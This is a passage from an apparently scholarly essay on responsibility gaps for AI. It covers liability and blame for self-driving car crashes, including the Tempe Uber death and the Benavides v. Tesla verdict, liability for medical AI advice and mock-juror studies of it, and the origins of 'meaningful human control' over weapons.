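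Ordinary people may not share the philosophers' assumption that responsibility must fall on a human or on nobody. *The Accountability Horizon* cites evidence that people spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved. This evidence may help predict how a jury would react, but it doesn't show that a program can deserve blame.

### Four gaps

Much of this disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four:

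- *The culpability gap.* Nobody deserves blame for a harm. Their example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- *The moral accountability gap.* People cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to give her patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- *The public accountability gap.* Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. In some American states, private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems used to allocate welfare benefits.
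- *The active responsibility gap.* The people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Soldiers may know the law but have too little training to use a new AI weapon lawfully.

Matthias and, for the most part, Sparrow wrote about culpability, although Sparrow's point about the relatives concerns accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call them both fatalists, meaning people who treat the gap as new and intractable. The label doesn't suit Matthias very well, since he ends by asking lawmakers to address the gap.

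The four gaps need different remedies. Insurance can compensate the victim of a blameless crash, but it provides no explanation of the crash. Software that displays its reasons may help the doctor talk to her patient without changing how much anyone is to blame for a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise Simpson and Müller for requiring only that risks be as low as technology allows. This standard could let engineers decide what counts as reasonable care, whereas courts in medical negligence cases have become less willing to let the medical profession decide.

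Others have adopted the scheme, including *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which uses it to analyse teams of humans and robot swarms in crisis management. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), however, calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

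Lauwaert and Oimann would also exclude cases that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crewman had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was badly designed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count this kind of combination of small contributions among the sources of culpability gaps, and point out that bureaucracies produced them long before learning machines did. Lauwaert and Oimann reply that several people were responsible for the disaster, and that the only difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved.

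Lauwaert and Oimann seem right about the ferry, and the distinction matters for cars and hospitals too. When investigators cannot find a culprit after a crash or a wrong diagnosis, there may be a real culpability gap, or they may not have finished investigating.

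## Who is responsible for a self-driving car

Sparrow used the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. The philosophers who applied it to cars mostly hoped the cars would succeed, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone. They dropped his conclusion that using such machines is wrong, and instead asked who should pay and who deserves blame when a car that is safer than most drivers hits someone.

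Responsibility depends largely on what the person in the car is supposed to do. Tesla's Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road. Some other cars can drive themselves in certain conditions, and the driver may look away until prompted to take over. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel.

### Sharing the cost among all users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that self-driving cars crash less often and less badly than the average driver. They first consider the manufacturer, which might stop developing the cars if it had to pay for every crash, but would lose a reason to improve them if it were fully protected from lawsuits. They favour limited liability, since even a 5 per cent fall in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States.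 A company that knowingly sold a dangerous car, as Ford did with the Pinto, would still be liable.

The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the people saved by self-driving cars would not be the same as the people killed. Suppose the cars save 20,000 people who would otherwise have died, but kill 4,000 who would have lived. That looks like sacrificing the second group for the first. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that we should judge the cars by the risk each person faces beforehand. A glued-in windscreen sometimes delays a rescue and someone dies as a result, but it makes everyone safer overall. They concede that this reply fails if the cars raise the risk for some identifiable group. The software in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so people who often cross that way may have been such a group.

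Next they consider requiring the user to watch the road and take over in an emergency. They accept this as long as it works. But cars in Germany had on average about one accident causing injury every 1.46 million kilometres, and self-driving cars would have fewer. Hardly anyone can stay alert for something that happens once in two million kilometres. If users typically can't intervene in time, convicting one for failing to do so is a form of defamation, because the state is telling the public something false about him. A duty to intervene therefore suits a transitional period best.

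They also consider holding the user responsible even if he has no such duty, because he knew the car might hurt someone. But every user took the same risk, and the one whose car crashed was merely unlucky. So they would have all users share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend on mileage. Users would pay because they take part in an activity that endangers others, and paying would not imply that they had done anything wrong.

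This is a good way to decide who pays, and it is close to what motor insurance already does. However, a common fund that paid for every crash would leave manufacturers little reason to be careful unless it could reclaim money from careless ones. The scheme also suits private cars better than taxis. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no more say in how it runs than a bus passenger does, so the company that operates it should probably carry the insurance.

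### The wish to punish someone

Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that compensating victims is relatively easy, because courts can make a company pay without proof of fault, or a public fund can pay instead. He thinks it is much harder to deal with a retribution gap, which arises when people want to see someone punished but no one deserves it.

Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people punish according to how blameworthy they think someone is, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for culprits. A robot lacks the mental capacities that guilt requires. Its makers may not have intended the harm, or been reckless or grossly negligent, and any remaining blame is spread thinly across a large team. People may therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher's assumption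 that ordinary negligence does not deserve retribution makes this gap wider.

One objection is that people could blame the machine, as a hotel owner does in the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher replies that a company might then design robots that attract blame the company itself deserves. Another objection is that senior managers could answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work, but warns that it could be unjust. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he may not have known about the crimes.

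Danaher worries that people will find scapegoats, or lose trust in courts that convict nobody, but unlike Sparrow, he doesn't object to the robots. He adds that opponents of retributive punishment might welcome the gap as a chance to make their case.

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the wish to punish is poor evidence that anyone ought to suffer. On the evolutionary account he adopts, anger spread among our ancestors because punishing people had useful consequences, such as deterrence, and it would have spread whether or not punishment had any value in itself. He concludes that people should learn to control the wish to punish when nobody is to blame, much as they should control an unconscious prejudice.

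That seems right, but Danaher's worry about scapegoats requires only that people have the wish and act on it. Kraaijeveld himself reports that after the Tempe death people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. The vans belonged to Waymo, not the company whose car had killed someone.

### The car as a supervised partner

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks that most of these cases leave no responsibility gap. He argues that a car doesn't choose where to go, and that engineers and lawmakers decide how it should drive, so people who see a gap are wrong to imagine the machine acting on its own. He compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two are acting together and the parent is in charge. Likewise,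 if an adult gets a child to carry the gun in a bank robbery, the adult is the one to hold responsible.

In the case of a car, either the user or the company may be in charge. Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus in California, Google admitted that it clearly bore some responsibility. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks that a driver who actively supervises the car is the responsible partner, but that responsibility shifts towards the company if its engineers monitor the car and keep updating it. He suggests asking:

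- Who is supervising the car?
- Who can start it, take over or stop it?
- Whose preferences does its driving style follow?
- Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

He proposes the same questions for military robots, so in this case an idea developed mainly for cars went back to the weapons debate.

Nyholm is right that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. But a driver may be assigned the role of supervisor without being able to supervise, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin feared. Calling him the partner in charge would then only repeat the manufacturer's terms of use, without showing that he is responsible. Nyholm's argument also doesn't establish that the responsible partner deserves punishment, so a retribution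 gap may remain. He accepts that real gaps could arise if people lost control of their machines and could neither stop nor update them.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

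The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but it kept changing how it classified her, so it could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent needless stops. The Volvo had its own automatic brakes, but Streetsblog reports that Uber had disabled them because they were incompatible with its system.

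Vasquez was watching a video on her phone. Tempe police concluded that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. But Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber admitted that it had underestimated how hard the drivers' task was. It also told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

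In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

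Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), published before any of these charges, opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. When an operator with little control becomes a moral crumple zone, the blame that falls on them protects the reputation of the system and the people behind it. Companies may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

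One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also left filters blocked for weeks rather than shut the reactor down to fix them.

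Vasquez is a less clear case. She deserved some of the blame, because she could see the road through the windscreen and had no good reason to be watching a video. Elish's idea fits Uber's treatment better, since no one from the company was charged, though it had decided to put one person in the car, disable the Volvo's automatic braking and delay the car's emergency response. Vasquez and Uber also share responsibility under Nyholm's questions. She could stop the car and was best placed to see the road, while Uber determined how it drove and understood how it worked. The crash therefore left little of a responsibility gap, since both she and the company had been careless.

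### How the law assigns the cost

Under German law, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, must compensate people it injures even if nobody did anything wrong, with a narrow exception for events such as natural disasters. Compulsory insurance covers the claim, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Because every keeper pays premiums, this system is already close to what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed.

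Germany could therefore keep its basic rule when it legislated for automated driving. A 2017 law allows drivers to turn their attention from the road while a highly automated system is driving, as long as they stay alert enough to take over when the system signals or when the need is obvious. The law also doubled the maximum compensation for crashes involving such systems and requires the car to record whether the driver or the system was in control. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas. A "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off remotely, and the car's keeper must insure the supervisor too.

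Britain dealt with compensation first, in a 2018 law. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with criminal responsibility and safety regulation. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised system is in control. The user-in-charge must still take over when the system properly requests it, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

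An "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally. If it doesn't, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from regulators is a crime, and a more serious one if it leads to a death. Senior managers can also be prosecuted. Parliament followed proposals from the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies, but the immunity also answers the philosophers' objection to convicting people who never had a real chance to intervene.

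Most of this still needed detailed regulations in 2026. In 2025 the government brought forward a permit scheme for pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, but said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no driver can rely on the immunity before then. In the European Union, a revised directive counts software as a product for liability purposes. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and should make it easier for victims to sue the maker of faulty driving software.

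### The Autopilot verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in Miami had to divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

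In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent, partly because it thought Autopilot's design had encouraged his inattention. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

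Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. An appeal was still pending in federal court in the summer of 2026. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, joined other groups in urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict. They argued that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard, and that the punitive damages were excessive.

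If the verdict stands, it will show that a court can divide the cost of such a crash between a person and a company under existing law. The case is a weak test of the responsibility gap, though, because McGee was supposed to be watching the road and the jury thought both sides had been careless. A crash involving a car that drove itself, and whose makers had taken every reasonable precaution, would be a harder case.

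Blame is less settled. In Florida, punitive damages require intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and Danaher would count either as deserving retribution. So the jury punished Tesla as well as making it pay for the harm, but it did not have to decide which engineer or executive deserved punishment. Danaher notes that fines on companies tend not to satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many wanted to see individual bankers punished. The 33 per cent figure divides the compensation and is little guide to how guilty anyone at Tesla is.

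Besides money or punishment, families may also want an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and leave. Kiener holds that the driver owes it to the parents to acknowledge his part in the death and explain what he did to avoid it. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if he fulfilled that duty.

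If the lorry drove itself, many people might owe the parents an answer, including the software engineers, the testers, the designers of the warning display and the user. Kiener concludes that responsibility for harm by AI is abundant and that the difficulty is coping with so much of it. Each of these people might well refer the parents to another. The British Act provides for official inspectors to investigate crashes and find their causes without assigning blame. The NTSB does similar work in the United States, and its report did more than the prosecution of Vasquez to explain why Herzberg died.

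## Who is responsible for medical AI

The argument about weapons fits medicine badly. Matthias imagined his lung-cancer classifier being used where there was no expert, but most medical AI advises a doctor, who can ignore it. It may, for example, mark a suspicious patch on a scan or suggest a dose. Unlike soldiers facing an enemy, patients also usually agree to a treatment knowing that it may fail, and if it does, they expect the doctor to tell them why.

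Hospitals also had to divide responsibility long before they used AI. A course of chemotherapy may depend on a pathologist, an oncologist, a pharmacist, a nurse and the drug's manufacturer. If the patient gets the wrong dose, investigators look for the people who should have noticed.

Somebody is almost always formally responsible, but that person may be a doctor who could not check the advice she followed. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* finds that professional guidance consistently leaves clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, and that this is hard to defend when they cannot realistically question the system's output. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors disagreed over whether they, their hospital or the developer would be liable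 for a bad AI recommendation in psychiatry. One expected that "it's still going to be the doctor". A doctor held responsible for advice she could not check could become a moral crumple zone, although she usually has more time to think than the driver of a test car.

### Deferring to software or overruling it

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, two German researchers, described this doctor's problem in 2020. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that a patient has one skin disease, and the software gives a similar score to a different disease. If a colleague disagreed with her, they could compare reasons, and each might spot a mistake in the other's thinking. The software often gives only the score. At best it highlights the part of the image that influenced the result, without explaining why that part matters.

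Comparing a doctor's confidence with a neural network's doesn't help much, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and a doctor's "80 per cent" may mean something different. Grote and Berens think that a doctor should defer only to a source she has reason to think is better placed than she is. She can judge a colleague's experience, but she has little basis for judging an opaque system. She may still be tempted to defer, since the software has probably learned from the judgements of many experts.

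The prospect of blame makes it more tempting to defer to the software. A doctor who follows it and is wrong can point to its output as evidence, whereas one who overrules it and is wrong seems to have ignored evidence. Grote and Berens therefore expect more defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what is safest for themselves.

One reply is that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly why they work, as Grote and Berens acknowledge. Trials show whether a drug works, and a hospital can likewise test software on its own patients and tell doctors how often it is wrong. That would give doctors some grounds for trusting or distrusting the software. But an overall error rate can hide poor results for particular groups, such as people with darker skin if the training images showed mostly pale skin. Doctors also can't use it to determine which of two conflicting diagnoses is right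 for a particular patient.

For such cases, Kempt and Nagel propose that the doctor make her own diagnosis and use the software as a second opinion. If the two diagnoses agree, she goes ahead, and if they don't, she consults another doctor. They admit that she might look at the software's answer first and fit her diagnosis to it, so they suggest software that responds only after she has committed to her own. The rule is sensible where a second doctor is available, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the software make the same mistake.

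### Explaining the decision to the patient

Matthias held that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control, and a doctor who can't tell why the software recommends a treatment lacks some of that knowledge. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that people are also responsible *to* anyone their decisions affect, and should be able to explain those decisions when asked. He writes mostly about cars and aircraft, but the idea suits medicine even better, since explaining things to patients is already part of a doctor's job.

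On this view the software only has to be transparent enough for the doctor to explain it to the patient. Coeckelbergh notes that people seldom expect a complete account of causes, and that a good explanation selects what the listener wants and needs to know. A patient considering surgery probably wants to know what the scan suggests, how often the software is wrong about people like her, whether the doctor agrees and what the alternatives are. She doesn't need to know what happened inside the neural network.

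This makes the duty achievable, but also easy to fulfil badly. A doctor might accept the software's answer and then give the patient medical-sounding reasons that played no part in her decision. Asking the doctor what would have changed her mind would be a better test.

The values built into medical software also need explaining. Grote and Berens cite an argument that software can bring back paternalism by ranking treatments according to its designers' priorities. A program may favor the treatment that offers the longest life when the patient would prefer one that causes less suffering. If the doctor doesn't tell her how the program ranks the options, she may never learn that she had a choice.

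It is less obvious that doctors must tell patients every time they use AI. Hatherley's *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024) rejects this duty and warns that compulsory disclosure could help people avoid accountability when they use a system badly. A line about AI on a consent form would tell most patients very little. But if a patient asks why her doctor chose a treatment, and the main reason was a program's recommendation, the doctor should say so.

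### Dividing responsibility among doctor, hospital and developer

IBM's Watson cancer software recommended some wrong treatments. Grote and Berens attribute these errors to training mostly on a small number of invented cases. A doctor who followed one of these recommendations would have made the final decision, but the developer chose the training cases, and the hospital bought the system and may have pressed its staff to use it. Grote and Berens suggest that responsibility in such cases may have to be collective or distributed, but they are unsure how the law would apply that idea.

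Coeckelbergh objects that calling responsibility distributed leaves open how to distribute it. Some people will deserve a larger share than others, and companies have an interest in playing down their part. Investigators also need to know who did what and when, which is hard to establish if the software and its data have passed through several organisations. Nyholm, Lang and their colleague propose that people take on some responsibility voluntarily, but a company facing a lawsuit may be reluctant to do so.

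A reasonable approach is to ask who could most easily have prevented the error. The developer should answer for the training data and publishing error rates. The hospital should answer for testing the system on its own patients and giving doctors time to use it properly. The doctor should notice what the software could not know, for example that the patient reacted badly to the same drug last year. This approach works only if the hospital records what the software displayed and when the doctor saw it. Without that record, investigators may have little evidence except the doctor's signature.

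### Handing over tragic choices

Most writers on the subject treat a responsibility gap as a loss, but Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are worth having. He focuses on tragic choices, where two moral obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. For example, a doctor may have the time and equipment to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Danaher thinks she will feel that she failed the other patient even if she follows a defensible rule, such as saving the most years of healthy life.

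He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who learns that he got married on a Saturday stops believing that it was a Friday. But someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still want the summer in New York. Moral conflicts, on this account, are like conflicts between desires rather than beliefs, because the outweighed obligation doesn't disappear.

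People cope with a tragic choice by pretending it isn't tragic, accepting responsibility for it, or passing it to someone else. Accepting responsibility can bring lasting guilt, and others may punish a doctor who had no good option. Passing the choice to another person moves the distress to them, but a machine, at least for now, feels none. Handing the choice to a machine fully relieves the doctor, though, only if everyone accepts that she doesn't have to answer for the result, which means accepting a responsibility gap.

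Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that weigh the competing values. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral choices. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent work, welcomed Danaher's challenge, though the reviewer had argued for closing accountability gaps around autonomous weapons.

Danaher accepts that a coin toss would sometimes do as well, but not when a health service has to divide money among many hospitals and treatments. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine divide the money are just as responsible as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that managers can be blameless for delegating the choice even if they would have been to blame for making it themselves, much as two farmers can reasonably take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator.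 He also thinks that people shouldn't blame anyone for a truly tragic choice. Because managers might call any awkward decision tragic to avoid blame, he wants open discussion before they delegate one. He also wants insurance funds for people who suffer unexpected harm.

Danaher also discusses the difficulty that software can make the tragic choice more obvious, because a triage program must contain a precise rule about matters such as age and the chance of survival, and somebody has to write or approve that rule. The people who write it have an advantage over the doctor at the bedside, because they can take weeks over it and don't know the patients. But a hospital can get that advantage without AI, by having a committee write a protocol or a separate team apply it. Danaher makes a good case against blaming anyone for such a choice, but the family of the patient who did not get the ventilator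 will still want to know why, and someone should have to explain the rule.

### Liability in the United States and Europe

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor had a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused the injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that the main difference is who judges the doctor. In the United States, a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Other EU countries have their own malpractice laws.

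Neither country has a general rule that protects doctors who follow AI advice or penalises those who reject it. Courts ask what a competent doctor would have done. If the system recommends the usual treatment and the doctor provides it, she has a strong defence. The American law professor Nicholson Price and two colleagues argued in 2019 that she would be safer rejecting an unusual recommendation, because the law favours standard care. That would discourage doctors from using AI in the cases where it might improve on standard care.

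Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, contrast the current use of AI output to help enforce the existing standard of care with an emerging proposal to make the output itself the standard. Under that proposal, a doctor who overruled the system would have to justify her decision.

*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability rules also influence which tools hospitals install and developers build. American hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence. Patients have found it harder to sue software developers, who can argue that the doctor made the decision. The EU's revised product liability directive should make such claims easier in Europe, but it does not change doctors' duty of care. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI.

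### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest can take years, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested Price's prediction on a national sample of American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the usual dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual one five times as large. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

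Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers, having excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The average ratings were:

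| Participants | Usual dose, AI agreed | Usual dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Price was right that giving the usual dose protects a doctor, but giving the dose the AI recommended protects her too. Among doctors who gave the same dose, Americans in 2020 rated those who had followed the AI 1.2 points higher. By 2023 the difference had shrunk to 0.4, and it isn't clear why. Rejecting unusual advice in favour of the usual dose brought no clear advantage in any of the four groups. The German doctors were the most lenient, and rated an unusual dose as highly as the usual one if the AI had recommended the unusual dose. They all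 came from four university hospitals, though, so they may not be typical of court experts.

Radiologists may be more likely to be found liable when AI spots something they missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. In the brain case, 56 per cent sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told how often the AI wrongly cleared scans. Being told the AI's error rates also made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it.

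Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study with 282 participants, published in March 2026 by some of the same researchers. In the case they judged, the AI flagged a scan, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75 per cent thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand.

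Grote and Berens's fear of defensive medicine therefore looks realistic. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, warns that radiologists now have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. But hospitals can reduce the pressure to agree by keeping records of error rates and having radiologists read each scan both before and after they see the AI's answer, much as Kempt and Nagel recommend. The experiments measured only how mock jurors assigned blame, and those jurors didn't sit through a trial. They didn't test whether reading a scan twice makes the diagnosis more accurate.

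### Systems that act without a doctor

A few systems work without a clinician reviewing each result. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, obtained European certification for software that reports chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions, after doctors have checked the first few hundred renewals.

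These systems come closer to Matthias's remote clinic, but they leave little responsibility gap in practice. The developers of IDx-DR accepted liability for its performance, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its system. Regulators can also withdraw such a system, as they can a drug, if it makes too many mistakes. The patient may find it harder to get an explanation, because no doctor has looked at her photographs. If the software wrongly clears her, the clinic that chose the system should have to explain what happened and how often such errors occur.

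### Meaningful human control in the clinic

In 2019 Fanny Ficuciello, Guglielmo Tamburrini and colleagues applied the idea of meaningful human control to surgical robots. Tamburrini, an Italian philosopher, has also written about autonomous weapons. With most surgical robots the surgeon's hands direct every movement, so control becomes an issue mainly when the robot performs a step by itself, such as a row of stitches. Ficuciello and colleagues proposed that the kind of control depend on how much the robot does alone and on the tissue it works on. Bone mostly stays where the scan showed it, so a surgeon might approve a plan and let the robot follow it. Soft tissue moves and changes shape, so the surgeon would need to keep watching and be ready to stop the robot.

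The phrase "meaningful human control" is vaguer when the AI only gives advice. In 2023 Eva Maria Hille, Patrik Hummel and Matthias Braun reviewed how the phrase is used in health care and found no settled concept. They suggested distinguishing between enabling, exercising and evaluating control. For example, a hospital might enable control by training its staff, a doctor might exercise it in treating a patient, and an auditor might later evaluate whether doctors are catching the software's mistakes.

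Meaningful human control partly repeats older medical duties. Doctors already have to use their own judgement, and informed consent gives patients a right to refuse that enemy soldiers don't have. But consent doesn't make an AI's advice more reliable, and professional duty falls mainly on the doctor. Neither requires a manager to give a radiologist time to read a scan before she sees the AI's answer, or a developer to publish error rates for different groups of patients. Meaningful human control would add something if it placed such obligations on hospitals and developers, but not if it only required doctors to stay in charge, since existing guidance already holds them responsible for advice they cannot check.

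## What meaningful human control means

The phrase "meaningful human control" was vague long before people applied it to hospitals. The campaign group Article 36 coined it in 2013, and campaigners and diplomats left much of its meaning open so that they could agree on the phrase. In 2018 two philosophers at Delft gave it an exact definition that some unattended weapons could satisfy.

### A demand on the British government

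In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but pointed to a 2011 Ministry of Defence note that seemed to contradict it. The note described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without asking a human, as a small technical step that would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of humanitarian law.

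Every weapon is under human control in some sense, because somebody sets the limits of its mission. Article 36 argued that this was not enough, and asked the government to commit itself to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Without knowing what ministers meant by human control, the group's director Thomas Nash warned, the country was "at risk of sleepwalking" into accepting these weapons, as IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported. Article 36 listed three requirements:

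- *Information.* The operator and the planners must know enough about the target area, the purpose of the mission, the reason for suggesting each target and the effects of the weapon.
- *Action.* A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

An attack could include several targets. But the group said control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration. An officer could not release a weapon for a week and claim to have controlled everything it did.

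Article 36 was less clear about existing weapons such as the Phalanx. It noted that people defend such weapons as lawful because the crew understand the sensors and control where and for how long the weapon operates. It criticized the ministry for offering no guidance on setting these limits, but it didn't say whether switching on a Phalanx counts as starting an attack.

### Why people who disagreed could use the phrase

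*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, notes that people had talked about "human control" of weapons before 2013, but credits the group Article 36 with the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate.

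UNIDIR thought the phrase appealed to governments because diplomats could discuss it without knowing any engineering or predicting how the technology would develop, and because Britain and the United States had already promised to keep some form of human control or judgement. A precise definition might not be necessary, since law-of-war treaties leave other terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", undefined.

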